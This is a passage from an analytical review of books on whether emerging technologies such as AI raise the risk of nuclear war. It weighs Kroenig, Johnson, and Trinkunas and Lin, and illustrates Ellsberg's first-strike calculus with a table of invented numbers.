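Trinkunas and Lin also see ways technology could help. Defenders can deceive sensors, much as protesters in Hong Kong used lasers and umbrellas against cameras in 2019. Large numbers of small satellites would be harder to destroy than a few big ones. They also suggest keeping old, hard-wired warning systems with human operators, which they say worked well throughout the Cold War. That assessment is too favorable, given the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the bear incident they recount, though people did catch the errors. They describe the 2024 statement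 by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as excluding AI from nuclear command and control, but it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Johnson is more cautious and keeps much of the older theory. Johnson takes three causes of inadvertent escalation from Posen (the security dilemma, confusion in war and offensive military plans) and examines how AI might intensify each. Johnson expects leaders to face much greater mental pressure, but says the new information environment does not fundamentally change why states escalate or hold back. The evidence supports revising Cold War theory in this way more than it supports abandoning it.

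In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) argues that both sides of this debate pay too much attention to technology and too little to what states want to do with it. In this view, the United States and its allies are broadly satisfied with the international order and would use new weapons to defend it, while Russia and China might use the same weapons to seize territory. The greatest nuclear danger would then come from a regional war that escalated. Kroenig therefore recommends that the United States keep its technological lead and deny military technology to Russia and China.

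Kroenig also calls "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because a government that fears for its weapons can do many things besides launching them. The restraint of the vulnerable teams in the war games supports this. Politics clearly does matter, since British submarines could destroy American cities and yet American officials don't worry about them.

The argument is weaker when a state becomes afraid without any adversary action. Kroenig finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China. McNamara and Bundy would have said much the same in 1962, but many Soviet officials did imagine an American first strike. China's government has to judge American intentions from the outside, so a larger American lead could frighten it even if Kroenig is right.

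Kroenig cites a count in which Moscow started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents. The count supports describing the Soviet Union as the more aggressive side, but it does not show why Moscow started those crises. Kroenig gives Cuba as an example of a Soviet challenge, and fear of American superiority was probably one cause of that crisis.

The claim that unequal power is safer than parity has a similar problem. Kroenig draws on research showing that states of similar strength fight more often, perhaps because they disagree about who would win. Few of the conflicts in such research were between nuclear-armed states. In addition, Japan and Egypt attacked opponents they knew were stronger, partly because they expected to fall further behind.

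### When a stronger threat makes things worse

Threats may stop a government from starting a war it is planning, but they do not fix the fault that caused a false warning, and they can make the warning easier to believe.

Ellsberg's formula shows how different weapons affect a frightened government. In an example with invented numbers, the government expects 60 units of harm from a war it starts and 100 from being struck first. Striking first looks better once it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely, because 60 divided by 100 is 0.6. The table, also with invented numbers, shows what happens when the government's rival builds new forces.

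| What the rival adds | Harm from starting a war | Harm from being struck first | Striking looks better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Submarines that would survive but could not disarm anyone | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Accurate missiles that could disarm but are easy to destroy | 60 | 150 | 40% |
| Both | 80 | 150 | 53% |

In the last row the rival could do more damage in either kind of war, yet the frightened government needs less evidence of an attack before striking than it did at the start. Angry speeches could add to the danger by making an attack seem more likely. In the third row, a threat that raised the government's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 to 45 per cent would be enough to make striking look better.

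Reassurance is also risky, because a government looking for an opportunity may take restraint for weakness. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a government is driven by opportunity or need. Kennedy went ahead with placing missiles in Turkey, which Khrushchev saw as a threat, partly because he thought cancelling them would encourage Khrushchev. The safest military measures are therefore those that work in both cases, such as putting missiles on submarines. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the United States could give up its silo-based missiles and rely on submarines and aircraft, so that a president could wait until nuclear explosions had confirmed an attack before responding.

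In 1960 Schelling suggested that after an accident each superpower should tell the other what had happened, show that it knew this was an accident, and ask the other to take no action for a while. Observers could check during a crisis that neither side was preparing a surprise attack, although they might also learn where the host's weapons were. More recently, Johnson suggests that better warning software might help China distinguish conventional missiles from nuclear ones, and would be most useful to states whose satellites and radars are less advanced than those of the United States and Russia.

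Schelling also worried about what would happen after the truth came out. If both sides had put their forces on high alert, the first to stand down would be exposed, but staying on alert would make further accidents and false alarms more likely. He recommended planning in advance how both sides could stand down together and verify that the other was doing so. Satellites could now do some of the checking in place of observers, but each government would have to be sure that the pictures were genuine.
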